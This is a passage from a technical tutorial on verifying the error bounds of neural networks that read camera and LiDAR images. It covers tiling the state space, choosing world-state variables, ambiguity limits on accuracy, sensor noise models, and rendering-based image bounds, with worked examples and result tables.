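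The comparison adds at most the tile's width to the error bound. Suppose the highest output u′ comes from a real image taken somewhere in the tile. The true value there is at most u, so the network's error on that image is at least u′ − u. Tiler's bound on overestimates is u′ − l, which is larger by u − l, the tile's width. The same argument works for the lowest output.

The cart reaches this limit. Its true worst error is 1.55 metres, while Tiler's bound is 2.55 metres with tiles 1 metre wide and 1.65 metres with tiles 0.1 metres wide.

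For the road camera, the comparison therefore accounts for at most 0.1 of the 3.54-unit gap between the sampled error and the bound. The rest comes from images that are in a bounding box but that the camera could never take, or from real errors that the sampling missed.

The box contains these extra images because it lets each pixel vary independently. As the camera moves sideways, a pixel on one edge of the centreline gets brighter while a pixel on the opposite edge gets darker. The box also contains images where both are at their brightest, which makes the line look wider than it is. The network has never received an image of such a road, but the solver includes its output for that image in the range [l′, u′]. With 512 pixels showing the road, there are a great many such combinations.

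### Choosing the tile size

Smaller tiles narrow both the truth range and the range of values each pixel can take. Yang and Rinard tried tile widths of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, and the bounds became lower and closer to the sampled errors as the tiles shrank.

The total time was shortest when the road tiles had a width of 0.2. Narrower tiles increased it because there were more of them. The tiles have two dimensions, so halving their width quadruples their number. Wider tiles also increased the total time, even though there were fewer of them. In a large tile each pixel has a wide range, so far more ReLUs can be either positive or negative, and each optimisation problem takes much longer to solve.

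The number of tiles grows quickly with the number of variables in the state. With ten variables, halving each tile's width in every direction would produce 1,024 times as many tiles. Yang and Rinard therefore expect Tiler to work well for problems with few state variables, even if the images have many pixels. For larger state spaces, they suggest verifying selected regions.

Small tiles help more in some places than in others, so if the tolerance is already known, Tiler can start with large tiles and divide only those that fail. Suppose the cart's tolerance is 2 metres. With ten tiles 1 metre wide, the four that cover positions from 0 to 4 pass. Splitting the other six in half gives twelve new tiles, and eleven of them pass. The last, from 9.5 to 10, has a bound of 2.05 metres, so it is split again, and both halves pass. This takes 24 calculations, compared with 40 if every tile were 0.25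 metres wide from the start.

Yang and Rinard call this adaptive tiling. For the road camera, they chose tolerances of 2.65 units and 3.69 degrees. In the earlier run, 99% of the state space had met each of these. They started with a tile width of 0.2 and gave the solver 5 seconds per problem. Whenever a tile exceeded a tolerance or the solver ran out of time, they divided the tile into four, stopping at a width of 0.05.

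| Tile width | Number of tiles | State space verified | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 60,000 | 13.5% | under 9.05 hours |
| 0.2 | 240,000 | 85.2% | under 9.05 hours |
| 0.05 | 3,840,000 | 99.7% | 45.5 hours |
| Adaptive, from 0.2 to 0.05 | varies | 99.7% | 9.05 hours |

Adaptive tiling verified as much of the state space as the smallest fixed tiles did, in a fifth of the time. It was faster because more than 80% of the state space passed at the initial width, so only the rest needed small tiles.

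### An unverified tile is not a demonstrated error

The network was the same in every row of the table. With tiles 0.4 wide, Tiler could not verify 86.5% of the state space, but with smaller tiles it proved that the network meets the tolerances in nearly all of that space. So most of those failures came from the verification method, not the network.

A tile can remain unverified because the network's error exceeds the tolerance there, because the bound overestimates the error, or because the solver ran out of time. With a tolerance of 0.75 units, the earlier tile with offsets from 10.0 to 10.1 and outputs from 9.4 to 10.9 fails because its bound is 0.9. If the camera can actually take the image that produces 10.9, the true offset is at most 10.1, so the error is at least 0.8 and exceeds the tolerance. If that image exists only in the bounding box, the network may still be accurate enough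 everywhere in the tile.

Even with a real image, we couldn't tell whether the network's error is within a tolerance of 0.85 unless we knew the camera's exact position. The error would be 0.8 if the offset is 10.1 and 0.9 if it is 10.0.

A failed proof from an exact solver is more informative in robustness verification. Yang and Rinard explain that if the mixed-integer method can't prove a network robust, a real counterexample exists. This is because the robustness specification covers exactly the inputs in the box around a labelled picture. Tiler's box encloses the inputs its specification covers but can also contain others, so an image that the solver finds in it may lie outside the specification. When Yang and Rinard inspected some of the failed tiles in their LiDAR study, they found some misclassified inputs that didn't look like the true shape and some that did.

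An engineer can check for a real failure by sampling states in the tile, generating their images and measuring the errors. An error above the tolerance is a counterexample, which others can reproduce from its known camera position. If no sampled error exceeds the tolerance, the tile remains unverified, and the engineer can divide it and try again.

Habeeb and colleagues automate this kind of search for a simulated vehicle that steers by camera. Their program follows whole regions of positions through the scene and sometimes finds a path that seems to hit an object. To check whether the collision can happen, the program works out which part of the starting region leads to it and computes an interval image for that part. If the network can't output the direction that leads to the object, the program discards the region. If the network might output several directions, the program splits the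 region and checks each piece. It reports a collision if any piece still hits the object, and dismisses the path if it can discard them all.

For the road camera, sampling had already found an offset error of 9.12 units, so no tile size could have brought the verified share to 100% at a tolerance of 2.65 units. The position with that error must lie in the 0.3% of the state space that adaptive tiling left unverified. The network's error may well be within the tolerance elsewhere in that 0.3%.

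## Choosing which world states to include

The road camera's state space has only two variables, the offset and the angle. Real roads also differ in width, lighting, weather and wear, and real cameras differ in height and tilt. Whoever writes the specification has to decide which of these to include in S. Including more of them makes the proof cover more situations, but it also takes more computation and can make it impossible for any network to achieve a small error.

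### Reported, nuisance and fixed variables

Reported variables are the ones the network has to output. Nuisance variables vary within S and change the image, but the network doesn't report them. Fixed variables have the same value in every state.

The same physical quantity can be a reported variable in one task and a nuisance variable in another. *Generate and Verify* (Serrano, Sylla and Warren, 2020) studies a network that estimates a car's distance from a lane marker. The car's yaw, its angle to the marker, varies in the state space, but the network returns only the distance, so yaw is a nuisance variable. The road camera's network has to report this angle, so yaw is a reported variable in that task.

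| System | Reported | Nuisance | Fixed (examples) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road camera | Offset, viewing angle | None | Camera height, road width |
| LiDAR facing a sign | Shape of the sign | Distance, angle | Sensor height |
| Taxiing aircraft | Distance from centreline, heading error | Position along the runway | Weather, time of day |
| Car near a lane marker | Distance to the line | Yaw | Pitch and roll of the camera |

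A quantity that affects neither the image nor the true answer, such as the road camera's position along the road, can safely be left out of S. On a real runway, position does affect the image, because the centreline is dashed and an aircraft sees a different part of the pattern as it rolls forward. Katz and colleagues account for this position with two latents, which are extra inputs to the network that simulates the camera, rather than with a state variable. Lighting and skid marks would also be nuisance variables in any specification that let them vary.

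### A proof covers one value of each fixed variable

Yang and Rinard list eleven fixed numbers for the road scene. Three are the widths of the road, its lines and their blurred edges, four are brightness levels, and four describe the camera. Other fixed conditions have no number. The road is straight and flat, the camera never tilts up or down, and no other vehicle hides a line. These conditions are easier to overlook because the formulas have no symbols for them that an engineer could turn into variables.

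One hypothetical network finds the centreline in the image and calculates the camera's offset from it. Another finds the right-hand side line, measures the camera's distance to it, and subtracts the result from 50 units, the distance between the two lines. Both return the exact offset for every state in S, so they satisfy any tolerance.

Suppose the camera is on a road whose side lines are 55 units from the centreline. The first network is still exact. The second measures a distance 5 units longer than before, so its estimate is 5 units too low, an error of about 25 centimetres. No proof based on the original specification could have distinguished the networks, because they give the same output for every image it covers. If S let the distance from the centreline to the side lines vary between 45 and 55 units, the second network's worst error would be 5 units, and a sound verifier could not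 prove a smaller bound.

### The cost of another variable

The number of tiles is the product of the numbers of intervals for each variable. The main road-camera run, with 800 intervals of offset and 1,200 of angle, took about 15 hours. Suppose we add the camera's height as a third variable and divide it into 100 intervals. This gives

800 × 1,200 × 100 = 96,000,000 tiles.

If each tile took as long as before, the run would last about 1,500 hours, or two months. A fourth variable with 100 intervals would increase that to 150,000 hours, or 17 years.

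The solver could also take longer on each tile, because every tile now includes a range of heights as well as a range of offsets and angles. If the height varies from 18 to 22 units (90 to 110 centimetres), each of the 100 intervals is 0.04 units wide, or 0.2% of the usual height. Raising the camera by 0.2% moves the point where a pixel's ray hits the road 0.2% further away. For a side line 90 units to one side, the point shifts by 0.18 units, more than the 0.1 units contributed by the range of offsets. This widens the pixel ranges, which slows the solver just as larger tiles do.

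Leaving the new variable undivided would save time, and the error bound would still be sound but probably too large to be useful. Each tile would include every height from 18 to 22 units, so a ray that hits the road 50 units to one side at the usual height could hit it anywhere from 45 to 55 units away. The side line and its blurred edges are only about 6 units across, so the pixel could show either bare road or the middle of the line. With ranges this wide, the solver would have to cover images with lines in many different places at once.

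Moving height out of S and into the observation process g doesn't avoid the problem. Each g(δ, θ) would then contain the images from all the heights, and a bounding box for them would be just as wide. A variable needs few intervals only if the image changes little over the variable's range.

Sometimes the software can remove a nuisance variable before the image reaches the network. Katz and colleagues shift the brightness of each processed image so that its pixels average 0.5. This should cancel most of the effect of brightening every pixel equally, but it would not cancel a shadow across half the runway.

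Even with several extra variables, tiling the state space requires far fewer cells than tiling the images. Katz and colleagues divided their two state variables into 128 intervals each, which produced 16,384 cells. Dividing each of their controller's 128 pixels into two intervals would produce 2¹²⁸ cells, a number with 39 digits.

### Operational design domains

Engineers in driving and aviation already define the conditions in which a system has to work, called its operational design domain (ODD). The British standards body BSI's glossary entry *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) takes its definition from SAE J3016, a standard for driving automation. It defines the ODD as the operating conditions that a driving system or one of its features is designed for. An ODD can restrict the weather, location and time of day, and require certain kinds of road or traffic to be present or absent.

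A 2026 European Commission amendment to its rules on automated driving defines automated valet parking as a parking feature that works within an ODD. A proposal for international guidance on automated driving, listed on GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, also ties each ODD to a single feature of the driving system. A car could therefore have one ODD for parking and another for motorways, just as two networks in the same car can have different state spaces.

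A United Nations regulation on automated driving is also close to adoption. UN News (2026) reported in June that manufacturers would have to support their safety claims with simulation, track tests and real-world trials, and that the rules should take effect in about a month. The formal United Nations (2026) notice, dated 30 July, gives a later start date. Countries have six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do.

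The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published guidance on machine learning in aviation that covers an operational domain for the whole system and an ODD for the part that uses machine learning. EASA is basing its planned rules on the second issue of this guidance, according to the terms of reference in its *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*. But *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) observes that developers have no further guidance on how to define either domain, and proposes a table-based format.

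An operational design domain (ODD), like a state space, limits the conditions in which a system has to work. However, an ODD can be a list of phrases such as "daylight" or "light rain", while a verifier needs variables with numerical ranges. An ODD for driving mainly describes the surroundings, so it may restrict a car to dry motorways without mentioning the car's offset within its lane, which a network might have to report. An ODD also has no observation process, so it does not define how light rain changes an image.

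In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) try to divide an operational design domain (ODD) into parts that engineers can count. They suggest using measurable quantities instead of categories where possible, such as a range of light levels instead of time of day. They also suggest merging related variables, such as the type and intensity of precipitation, but warn that this can hide differences that matter for safety. After removing combinations that are impossible or harmless, they divide the rest into bins, which are similar to tiles.

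Stefani and colleagues use the example of VerticalCAS, a system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. It has five variables: the difference in altitude, the vertical speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they are closest, and the previous advice. Dividing these into 100, 32, 32, 60 and 9 bins gives 55,296,000 combinations. They then use a single bin for the previous advice and assume that the other aircraft flies level, which leaves 192,000.

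Next they use the physics of the encounter to remove combinations. A near collision means passing within 100 feet vertically. The pilot's aircraft can climb or descend at up to 3,200 feet per minute, so it can cover at most 320 feet vertically in six seconds. An altitude difference above 420 feet six seconds before the closest point therefore can't lead to a near collision. Excluding these cases and those where the two aircraft are moving apart vertically leaves 76,416 combinations.

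This last reduction assumes that the other aircraft flies level. If it could also climb or descend at 3,200 feet per minute, the two could close a vertical gap of 640 feet in six seconds, and altitude differences of up to 740 feet would be dangerous. Stefani and colleagues point out that the calculation must add the two vertical speeds when both can vary. They would also let engineers remove combinations that are merely unlikely, but only if the certification authority agrees.

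Their method establishes less than a proof does, because a bin counts as covered once a single test falls inside it, whether or not the system behaved correctly. A verified tile has an error bound for every state it contains. Stefani and colleagues therefore call coverage necessary but not sufficient for safety. They found that 1.97 million rows of existing simulation data, collected for other purposes, covered only 2,001 of the 76,416 combinations, or 2.6%.

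### When one image has several true answers

Adding a variable to S can also make the task itself harder, because states with different true answers may produce the same image, just as several cart positions can produce the same reading. The cart's half-metre limit is one case of a general rule. Suppose m is the smallest possible truth for an image x, and M is the largest. Whatever number the network returns, its output error is at least M − f(x) and at least f(x) − m. These two quantities add up to M − m, so they can't both be less than half of it. Therefore

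e(x) ≥ (M − m) / 2.

The best possible output is the midpoint between m and M, which makes the worst-case error half the spread. More training data or a larger network can't reduce this error. Over the whole specification, every network's worst-case error is at least half the largest spread of any image.

Engineers can check a specification before training a network by looking for states in S that can produce the same image but have different true values. If two such values differ by 6 units, no network can guarantee an error below 3 units. Dividing the tiles further won't lower this limit, because it comes from the specification and not from the verifier.

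A single image shared by world states of different classes is enough to rule out perfect classification. In the LiDAR example, an ideal flat sign seen exactly edge-on has no width, so the laser beams miss it and return the same distances whether it is a square, a triangle or a circle. Yang and Rinard limit the viewing angle to 45 degrees, which excludes this case.

Only differences in the variables the network reports count towards the spread, so ambiguity about a nuisance variable is harmless by itself. For example, two positions along a runway may produce the same image because the centreline dashes repeat. If the aircraft's offset and heading are the same at both positions, the same output is correct for both.

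### A road that looks the same at every size

A camera 10 centimetres above a one-tenth scale model of the road takes the same picture as a camera 1 metre above the real one. We can check this with the earlier formula for the point where a pixel's ray hits the road. With h for the camera's height, the sideways position of that point is

X = δ + (h / b)(a cos θ − sin θ).

If we multiply the offset δ and the height h by a factor k, X also scales by k. If we also multiply the widths of the road, the lines and their blurred edges by k, the ray hits the same part of the same line. Every pixel therefore keeps its brightness, and the viewing angle θ doesn't change.

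In Yang and Rinard's specification, k is always 1. Suppose we instead allow any value from 0.9 to 1.1. The following three states then produce the same image:

| Factor k | Camera height | Centreline to side line | True offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 18 units | 45 units | 27 units |
| 1.0 | 20 units | 50 units | 30 units |
| 1.1 | 22 units | 55 units | 33 units |

An image that corresponds to an offset of 30 when k is 1 can therefore come from any offset between 27 and 33. The best answer is 30, which can still be wrong by up to 3 units, or about 15 centimetres.

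The lower limit on the error grows with the offset. When the camera is directly above the centreline, scaling the scene doesn't change any value the network has to report. If S still includes only offsets of up to 40 units, the most ambiguous images have true offsets ranging from 32.7 to 40, so the worst error can't be below 3.64 units. The adaptive tiling run used an offset tolerance of 2.65 units, which no network could meet throughout this larger state space.

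The ambiguity arises only when all the lengths change by the same factor. If the camera's height varies but the road's dimensions stay the same, a higher camera makes the lines look closer together, so the image contains enough information to work out the height and then the offset. Varying the height alone therefore increases the computation needed for verification but doesn't create this limit on accuracy. Letting the height and all the road's dimensions vary independently by 10% would bring the limit back, because S would again include cases where they all change by the same factor.

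If real roads and cameras vary in this way, leaving k fixed at 1 would lower the stated limit but not the error the network could make. The existing proof guarantees that the network's estimate is within 12.66 units of 30 for the image in the table. If the image comes from the scene with k equal to 1.1, the true offset is 33, and the estimate could be off by up to 15.66 units. Yang and Rinard's program for detecting images outside the specification flagged all 500 test images of a wider road with a double centreline, but no such program could catch this error, because the image is identical to one that the specification covers.

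### Ways to deal with ambiguity

The simplest remedy is to narrow S. Restricting k to between 0.99 and 1.01 lowers the limit at an offset of 30 from 3 units to 0.3, but this is a real improvement only if k stays in that range in practice. A manufacturer can measure a camera's height when installing it, but a heavy load will lower the car. Knowing the exact height removes the ambiguity even if road widths vary, because the height provides the scale for everything else in the image.

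If nobody can guarantee the height, another sensor can measure it. An additional measurement can only rule out possible truths, so it can't raise the limit. A second camera a known distance to the side would work, say 4 units to the right of the first. Each image gives the ratio of that camera's offset to its height. On the normal road the two ratios are 30/20 = 1.5 and 34/20 = 1.7, and dividing 4 by the difference of 0.2 gives a height of 20. On the road with k equal to 1.1 they are 33/22 = 1.5 and 37/22 ≈ 1.68, and the same calculation gives 22.

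Two frames from one moving camera can provide the same information, but only if another sensor measures how far the camera moved sideways between them. Moving straight along the idealised road would not change the image. Extra sensors and frames also make verification harder, because the network has more inputs and the state may need new variables for the movement between frames or for errors in the cameras' spacing. If that spacing is uncertain by 1%, so is the height, and the limit at an offset of 30 is again about 0.3 units.

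The network could also return a range instead of a single number. For the image in the table, the correct range would be 27 to 33. The specification would require the range to include every possible true value and would limit its width, since otherwise a network could satisfy it by always returning −40 to 40. The range gives the controller a measure of how uncertain the camera's position is, but doesn't reduce that uncertainty, so the controller has to act safely for every value in the range. A classifier could similarly return several shapes when it can't tell them apart.

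The network may also be able to report something that the image does determine. In all three scenes in the table, the camera is 60% of the way from the centreline to the side line. A network that reports this fraction avoids the ambiguity. The fraction may be enough to keep a car in its lane, but not to decide whether the car can pass a parked truck with half a metre to spare.

Finally, the engineer can accept a larger tolerance if the rest of the system can handle it. A fixed tolerance for the offset would have to be at least 3.64 units, and it would allow the same error near the centreline, where this ambiguity almost disappears. A tolerance of 10% of the true offset would fit the problem better. For the image in the table, a network could meet it by returning 29.7, which is 10% too high if the true offset is 27 and 10% too low if it is 33.

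## Observation processes written from camera and sensor geometry

After choosing the world states, an engineer also has to define an observation process g, which maps each state to the images it can produce. Cameras and laser sensors follow known physical laws, so the engineer can write g as equations. A proof based on those equations covers the images a network receives only if the equations match the real sensor closely enough.

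### The pinhole camera

The simplest model treats the camera as a box with a hole so small that only one ray of light reaches each point on the back wall. The road-camera model follows the ray from each pixel's centre through the hole to the first surface it hits, and uses the brightness there as the pixel's value.

A point x units to the side of the camera, y units below it and z units ahead appears in the image at

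(f x / z, f y / z),

measured sideways and downwards from the centre. Here f is the focal length, the distance from the hole to the image. In Yang and Rinard's road scene, f is 1 and each pixel is 0.16 wide. A side line 50 units to the right of the camera appears about 3 pixels right of centre where it is 100 units ahead, and 1.6 pixels right of centre where it is 200 units ahead. This is why the lines converge towards the horizon.

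This model leaves out blur. A real pixel collects light from an area, while the model traces a single ray from the pixel's centre. In the row just below the horizon, neighbouring rays hit the road 40 units apart. Suppose the camera is 10 units left of the centreline and points straight ahead. One ray lands 30 units left of the centreline and the next 10 units right of it, so both miss the line and return the value for bare road, about 76. In a real camera, the line would fill about a tenth of one of these pixels and raise its value to about 87. Poor focus and movement during the exposure would spread the line further.

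The exposure is also fixed, so bare road always comes out at about 76. A camera that let in 20% more light on a dark day would record 92. There are no shadows either, because each point on the road has a constant brightness. Adding shadows would take a second ray, from the point towards the sun, to check whether anything blocks the light.

Nothing stands on this road, so no object can hide a line. Stopping each ray at the first surface it hits would handle a parked car correctly, but it would make pixel values jump. When a ray just misses the car, a slight camera movement can switch its pixel from showing the road to showing the car.

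An engineer can add some of these effects to g. Letting the exposure vary by 10% either way would widen a pixel range from 142–148 to about 128–163. The resulting error bound would still be sound, but because the ranges treat each pixel separately, the verifier would also have to allow for images in which one pixel is overexposed and its neighbour underexposed. Making exposure a state variable and dividing it into intervals would exclude most of these images, but would require more tiles.

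### Noise with and without a limit

Bounded noise is easy to include. If a camera's electronics can shift each pixel by at most 2 grey levels, the range of 142 to 148 becomes 140 to 150. The bounding box then contains every noisy image, and the error bound holds in every case.

For Gaussian noise, which allows only a probabilistic guarantee, Yang and Rinard choose a box B for each tile that almost certainly contains the reading:

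P(x ∈ B) > 1 − ε for every state s in the tile,

where x is a random reading taken in state s and ε is a small probability. The error bound for the tile then holds with probability at least 1 − ε in each of its states.

The box has to be wide because a single measurement outside its range puts the whole input outside the box. For a sensor with 1,024 independent measurements, the probability that all of them fall inside depends on how many standard deviations the box adds on each side:

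| Standard deviations added | Probability that all 1,024 measurements fall inside |
|---|---|
| 3 | 6% |
| 4 | 94% |
| 5 | 99.94% |
| 6 | 99.9998% |

The figure for 5 standard deviations depends on the noise being Gaussian, but not on the measurements being independent. Each measurement falls outside that range with a probability of about 0.00000057, so the probability that any of the 1,024 does is at most the sum of these, or 0.06%.

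The guarantee applies to each reading separately. A sensor that takes ten readings a second would produce about 21 an hour that fall outside a box of 5 standard deviations. The network may still be right about those readings, but the proof doesn't cover them.

### The LiDAR study

Yang and Rinard used this approach in their second example, the network that recognises signs from LiDAR measurements. The sign is flat and stands on a post. It is a square 10 units wide, an equilateral triangle with sides of 10 units, or a circle 10 units across. The sensor is level with the middle of the sign and always faces it, from a distance of 30 to 60 units and an angle of up to 45 degrees to either side.

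The sensor sends out 1,024 laser beams in a 32 by 32 grid, and each beam returns the distance to the first object it hits. Anything more than 300 units away reads as 300. The measurements have Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 units, or 0.1% of the maximum range. Unlike the road scene, this one includes occlusion, because the sign hides whatever is behind it.

The network receives little information about the sign when it is far away. At 60 units, neighbouring beams hit the sign 1.5 units apart, so only a 6 by 6 grid of beams hits a square sign directly in front of the sensor.

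For each shape, Yang and Rinard divided the angle into 90 intervals and the distance into 60, which gave 5,400 tiles. The distance intervals are about 0.25 units wide near the sign and 1 unit wide at the far end, so that the sign's apparent size changes by roughly the same amount across each. They calculated the shortest and longest distance each beam could measure within a tile and extended this range by five standard deviations, or 1.5 units, at each end. The resulting box contains all 1,024 measurements with a probability above 0.999.

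The experiments used an ordinary convolutional network, trained on 50,000 examples of each shape, and a binarized network, whose weights can only be −1, 0 or 1 and whose neurons output only 0 or 1. A logic solver can check the binarized network much faster.

| Network | Tiles per shape | Time | State space verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5,400 | 4.8 hours | 96.9% |
| Ordinary | 21,600 | 9.9 hours | 98.6% |
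| Ordinary | Adaptive | 2.1 hours | 98.6% |
| Binarized | 5,400 | 35 seconds | 96.3% |
| Binarized | 21,600 | 181 seconds | 98.3% |
| Binarized | Adaptive | 35 seconds | 98.3% |

The network's answer for the triangular sign was verified at every distance and angle. The remaining failures were all on squares and circles. Binarizing the network gave a speedup of 200 to 500 times with very little loss of coverage.

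### Why some counterexamples look like the wrong sign

Some misclassified inputs did not look like the true shape, which Yang and Rinard attribute to the extra space in the bounding boxes. Given the geometry of the scene, a box for a square sign can even contain the measurements of a circular one.

Suppose a tile covers distances from 56 to 58 units, with the sensor directly in front of a square sign. A 6 by 6 grid of beams hits the square from 58 units, and an 8 by 8 grid hits it from 56. The 28 beams around the edge therefore hit the square at some distances in the tile and miss it at others. Two of them hit the post when they miss the square. The other 26 can return anything from about 56 units to the maximum of 300.

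As the sensor approaches a real square, these beams all start to hit it at the same distance, 57.14 units. The box lets each beam hit or miss independently, so it contains an input in which the beams in the middle of each side hit the sign and those near the corners miss. A circular sign produces this pattern from 56 units away, so a network that correctly identifies the circle will fail the check for the square.

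Smaller tiles make such cases rarer because fewer of them contain a distance at which beams switch. But a tile that includes 57.14 units would fail at any size, because the 1.5 units added for noise would keep a circle's measurements inside the tile's box.

Yang and Rinard take the misclassified inputs that did look like the true shape as signs that the network may be fragile around them.

### Building the camera into the network

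A verifier could avoid bounding boxes if it analysed the camera and the network together. Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022) do this in *NNLander-VeriF* for an aircraft that lands using a camera. They rewrite the pinhole camera as a neural network with weights chosen by hand and attach it to the front of the aircraft's control network. The combined network takes the aircraft's state as input, so an ordinary verifier can analyse it over a range of states.

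The scene contains only the two edges of a runway, 40 metres apart and 3,000 metres long. Each pixel is 1 if an edge passes through it and 0 otherwise.

Perspective requires dividing by distance, but a ReLU network can only represent piecewise linear functions. Santa Cruz and Shoukry avoid this problem by using the image positions of the two ends of a runway edge to describe the aircraft's state, which moves the division out of the network. If the ends appear at (p, q) and (r, s), the state variables are p, q, r, s and ps − qr.

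To decide whether a pixel is lit, the network checks whether the runway edge crosses any of the pixel's four sides. It crosses a side if the two ends of the runway edge lie on opposite sides of the line through that side, and the two corners at the ends of that side lie on opposite sides of the runway edge. Each of these conditions compares the signs of two numbers, and with the fifth variable included, all of these numbers are weighted sums of the inputs. To compare the signs of a and b, the network calculates

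|a + b| − |a| − |b|.

This is 0 if the signs match and negative if they differ. For 2 and 3 it gives 5 − 2 − 3 = 0, and for 2 and −3 it gives 1 − 2 − 3 = −4. Two ReLUs are enough to calculate an absolute value, since |x| = max(x, 0) + max(−x, 0).

The camera network reproduces the pinhole image exactly, and its pixels stay linked because they all depend on the same few inputs. But if the verifier gives each of the five variables its own range, it also allows combinations that match no real runway edge, because the fifth variable depends on the other four.

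The method needs 68 ReLUs per pixel for each of the two runway edges. A 16-by-16-pixel image therefore needs 34,816 ReLUs for the camera, compared with 256 in the controller. Santa Cruz and Shoukry divided the state space into 4,096 regions and checked the controller's commands, not a measurement error. The regions they report on took an average of 76 seconds each, and at that rate all 4,096 would take about 86 hours. They acknowledge that the method can't include image noise and needs a lot of computation as the number of pixels grows.

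### Moving the parts of a picture

*Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) treats an image as a stack of cut-outs that can move separately. One example is Acrobot, a standard control task with two jointed arms. The first arm rotates about a fixed point, and the second rotates about the end of the first, so the second arm's position in the image depends on both joint angles.

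Each part i has a picture Yᵢ and a mask αᵢ, which is 1 where the part covers the background and 0 elsewhere. With two parts in front of a background Y₀, the image is

Y = α₂Y₂ + (1 − α₂)(α₁Y₁ + (1 − α₁)Y₀).

The second part hides the first wherever they overlap, so the model includes occlusion as long as the order of the parts doesn't change.

The existing tool DeepG bounds the pixels of each moving part with linear functions of the movement, which are more informative than fixed ranges. Suppose an arm turns by t degrees, with t between 0 and 5, and one pixel brightens as the arm turns. A linear bound might place the pixel between 100 + 8t and 110 + 8t, which is only 10 grey levels wide for any given t. A fixed range would have to cover every angle, so it would run from 100 to 150.

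Linear bounds also preserve some links between pixels. If a pixel on the other side of the arm darkens and lies between 140 − 8t and 150 − 8t, its fixed range is also 100 to 150. A bounding box would allow both pixels to be 150 at once, but the linear bounds do not, because the first can only reach 150 when t is 5, and the second is then at most 110.

Estornell and colleagues combine the bounds for the separate parts into bounds for the whole image, then follow these through the controller to find which states the system can reach. They tested the method in simulation on Acrobot, balancing a pole on a cart, and swinging a pendulum. For colour images of 100 by 100 pixels, bounding the image took 4.3 seconds for the pendulum, 17.3 seconds for the cart and 26.2 seconds for Acrobot. Increasing the image size from 10 by 10 pixels to 100 by 100 multiplied the number of pixels by 100 but the time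 for Acrobot by only 11.

The bounds on future states tended to be looser at higher resolutions. It isn't clear why, because each resolution had its own trained controller, and some controllers may behave less predictably than others.

The method requires a scene that divides into separate parts with known movements, as these simulated scenes do. The general definition of a geometric transformation also includes changes in brightness and contrast, so it could account for exposure, but the experiments tested only movements of the parts. A street scene would be harder, because driving past a parked car reveals a side of it that a flat cut-out doesn't contain.

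### Scenes reconstructed from photographs

Gaussian splatting represents a scene as many soft, coloured, three-dimensional blobs. *Computer vision training dataset generation for robotic environments using Gaussian splatting* (2025) describes how software builds such a scene from photographs. The software first works out where the camera was for each photograph and locates a sparse set of points in the scene. It turns these points into blobs, renders an image from each camera position, compares it with the photograph, and adjusts the blobs until the two match closely.

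Each blob is densest at its centre μ and fades out according to a Gaussian function. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) gives its density at a point p as

G(p) = exp(−½ (p − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (p − μ)),

where the matrix Σ sets its size, shape and orientation. To find the colour of a pixel, the renderer goes through the blobs from front to back. It adds each blob's colour cᵢ, weighted by the blob's opacity αᵢ at that pixel and by the share of light that the blobs in front let through:

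C = Σᵢ cᵢ αᵢ (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) … (1 − αᵢ₋₁).

Suppose a dark blob with brightness 0.2 and opacity 0.6 is in front of a white one with brightness 1 and opacity 0.5. The pixel's brightness is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.32. If the white blob is in front, the pixel's brightness is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.56.

*Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) computes bounds on every image such a scene can produce as the camera moves and turns within a given range. It replaces each step of the renderer with linear upper and lower bounds, but two steps need special treatment.

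The first is the order of the blobs, which may change as the camera moves. A simple method that bounds the sorted list can count the same blob in several places. Li and colleagues avoid sorting by checking, for every pair of blobs, whether one is in front of the other. In a test with three blobs, the upper bound on a pixel's red value fell from 0.653 to 0.575, while the highest value they found by sampling was 0.574.

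The second is inverting a matrix to find each blob's shape in the image. For long, thin blobs the matrix is nearly singular, so a small uncertainty in its entries becomes a large one in the inverse. In one example, entries that varied by less than 0.004 produced an inverse with an entry anywhere from 38 to 52. Li and colleagues got much tighter bounds by rebuilding the scene with a penalty on thin blobs.

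The table gives results for five of the six scenes tested, with camera movements in each scene's own length units. The gap is the average distance between a pixel's upper and lower colour bounds. Its maximum is 1.73, when a pixel could be anything from black to white.

| Scene | Blobs | Camera movement | Image size | Time | Gap from bounds | Gap from sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lego bulldozer | 56,989 | ±0.1 in every direction | 80 × 80 | 45 min | 0.85 | 0.31 |
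| Pine trees | 113,368 | ±10 in one direction | 72 × 72 | 82 min | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Airport | 878,217 | ±0.5 in every direction | 160 × 160 | 20 min | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| Garden | 524,407 | ±0.05 in one direction | 100 × 100 | 5 min | 1.10 | 0.08 |
| Tree stump | 751,333 | ±0.002 in every direction | 200 × 200 | 10 min | 0.12 | 0.01 |

Sampling can miss extreme values, so the true gap lies between the last two columns. In the garden scene, the bounds were nearly 14 times as wide as the sampled range. The airport's gap of 0.64 corresponds to about 94 grey levels per colour if all three colours vary equally, so a verifier would have to handle a very large set of images. Splitting the camera's range into smaller parts tightens the bounds but takes longer. For the pine trees, using 200 parts instead of 100 lowered the gap from 0.47 to 0.41 and raised the time from 48 minutes to 82.

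The method can also vary the scene itself. Li and colleagues changed the colour of two trees, moved them by up to a metre and made them more transparent, and bounded the resulting images for each change. They did not verify a network with these bounds, and left the verification of complete systems to future work.

### Realism, tightness and cost

| Model | What the scene can contain | How it describes a set of images | Largest image tested | Reported time |
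|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and Rinard's road camera | A flat road with three lines | A range for each pixel | 32 × 32, grey | 15 hours on 40 processors for 960,000 tiles |
| Santa Cruz and Shoukry | Two runway edges | A camera network that takes the state as input | 16 × 16, black and white | 76 seconds per region |
| Estornell and colleagues | Flat parts that move separately | Linear bounds for each pixel | 100 × 100, colour | 4 to 26 seconds per image bound |
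| Li and colleagues | Three-dimensional scenes built from photographs | A range for each colour of each pixel | 200 × 200, colour | 10 minutes per image bound |

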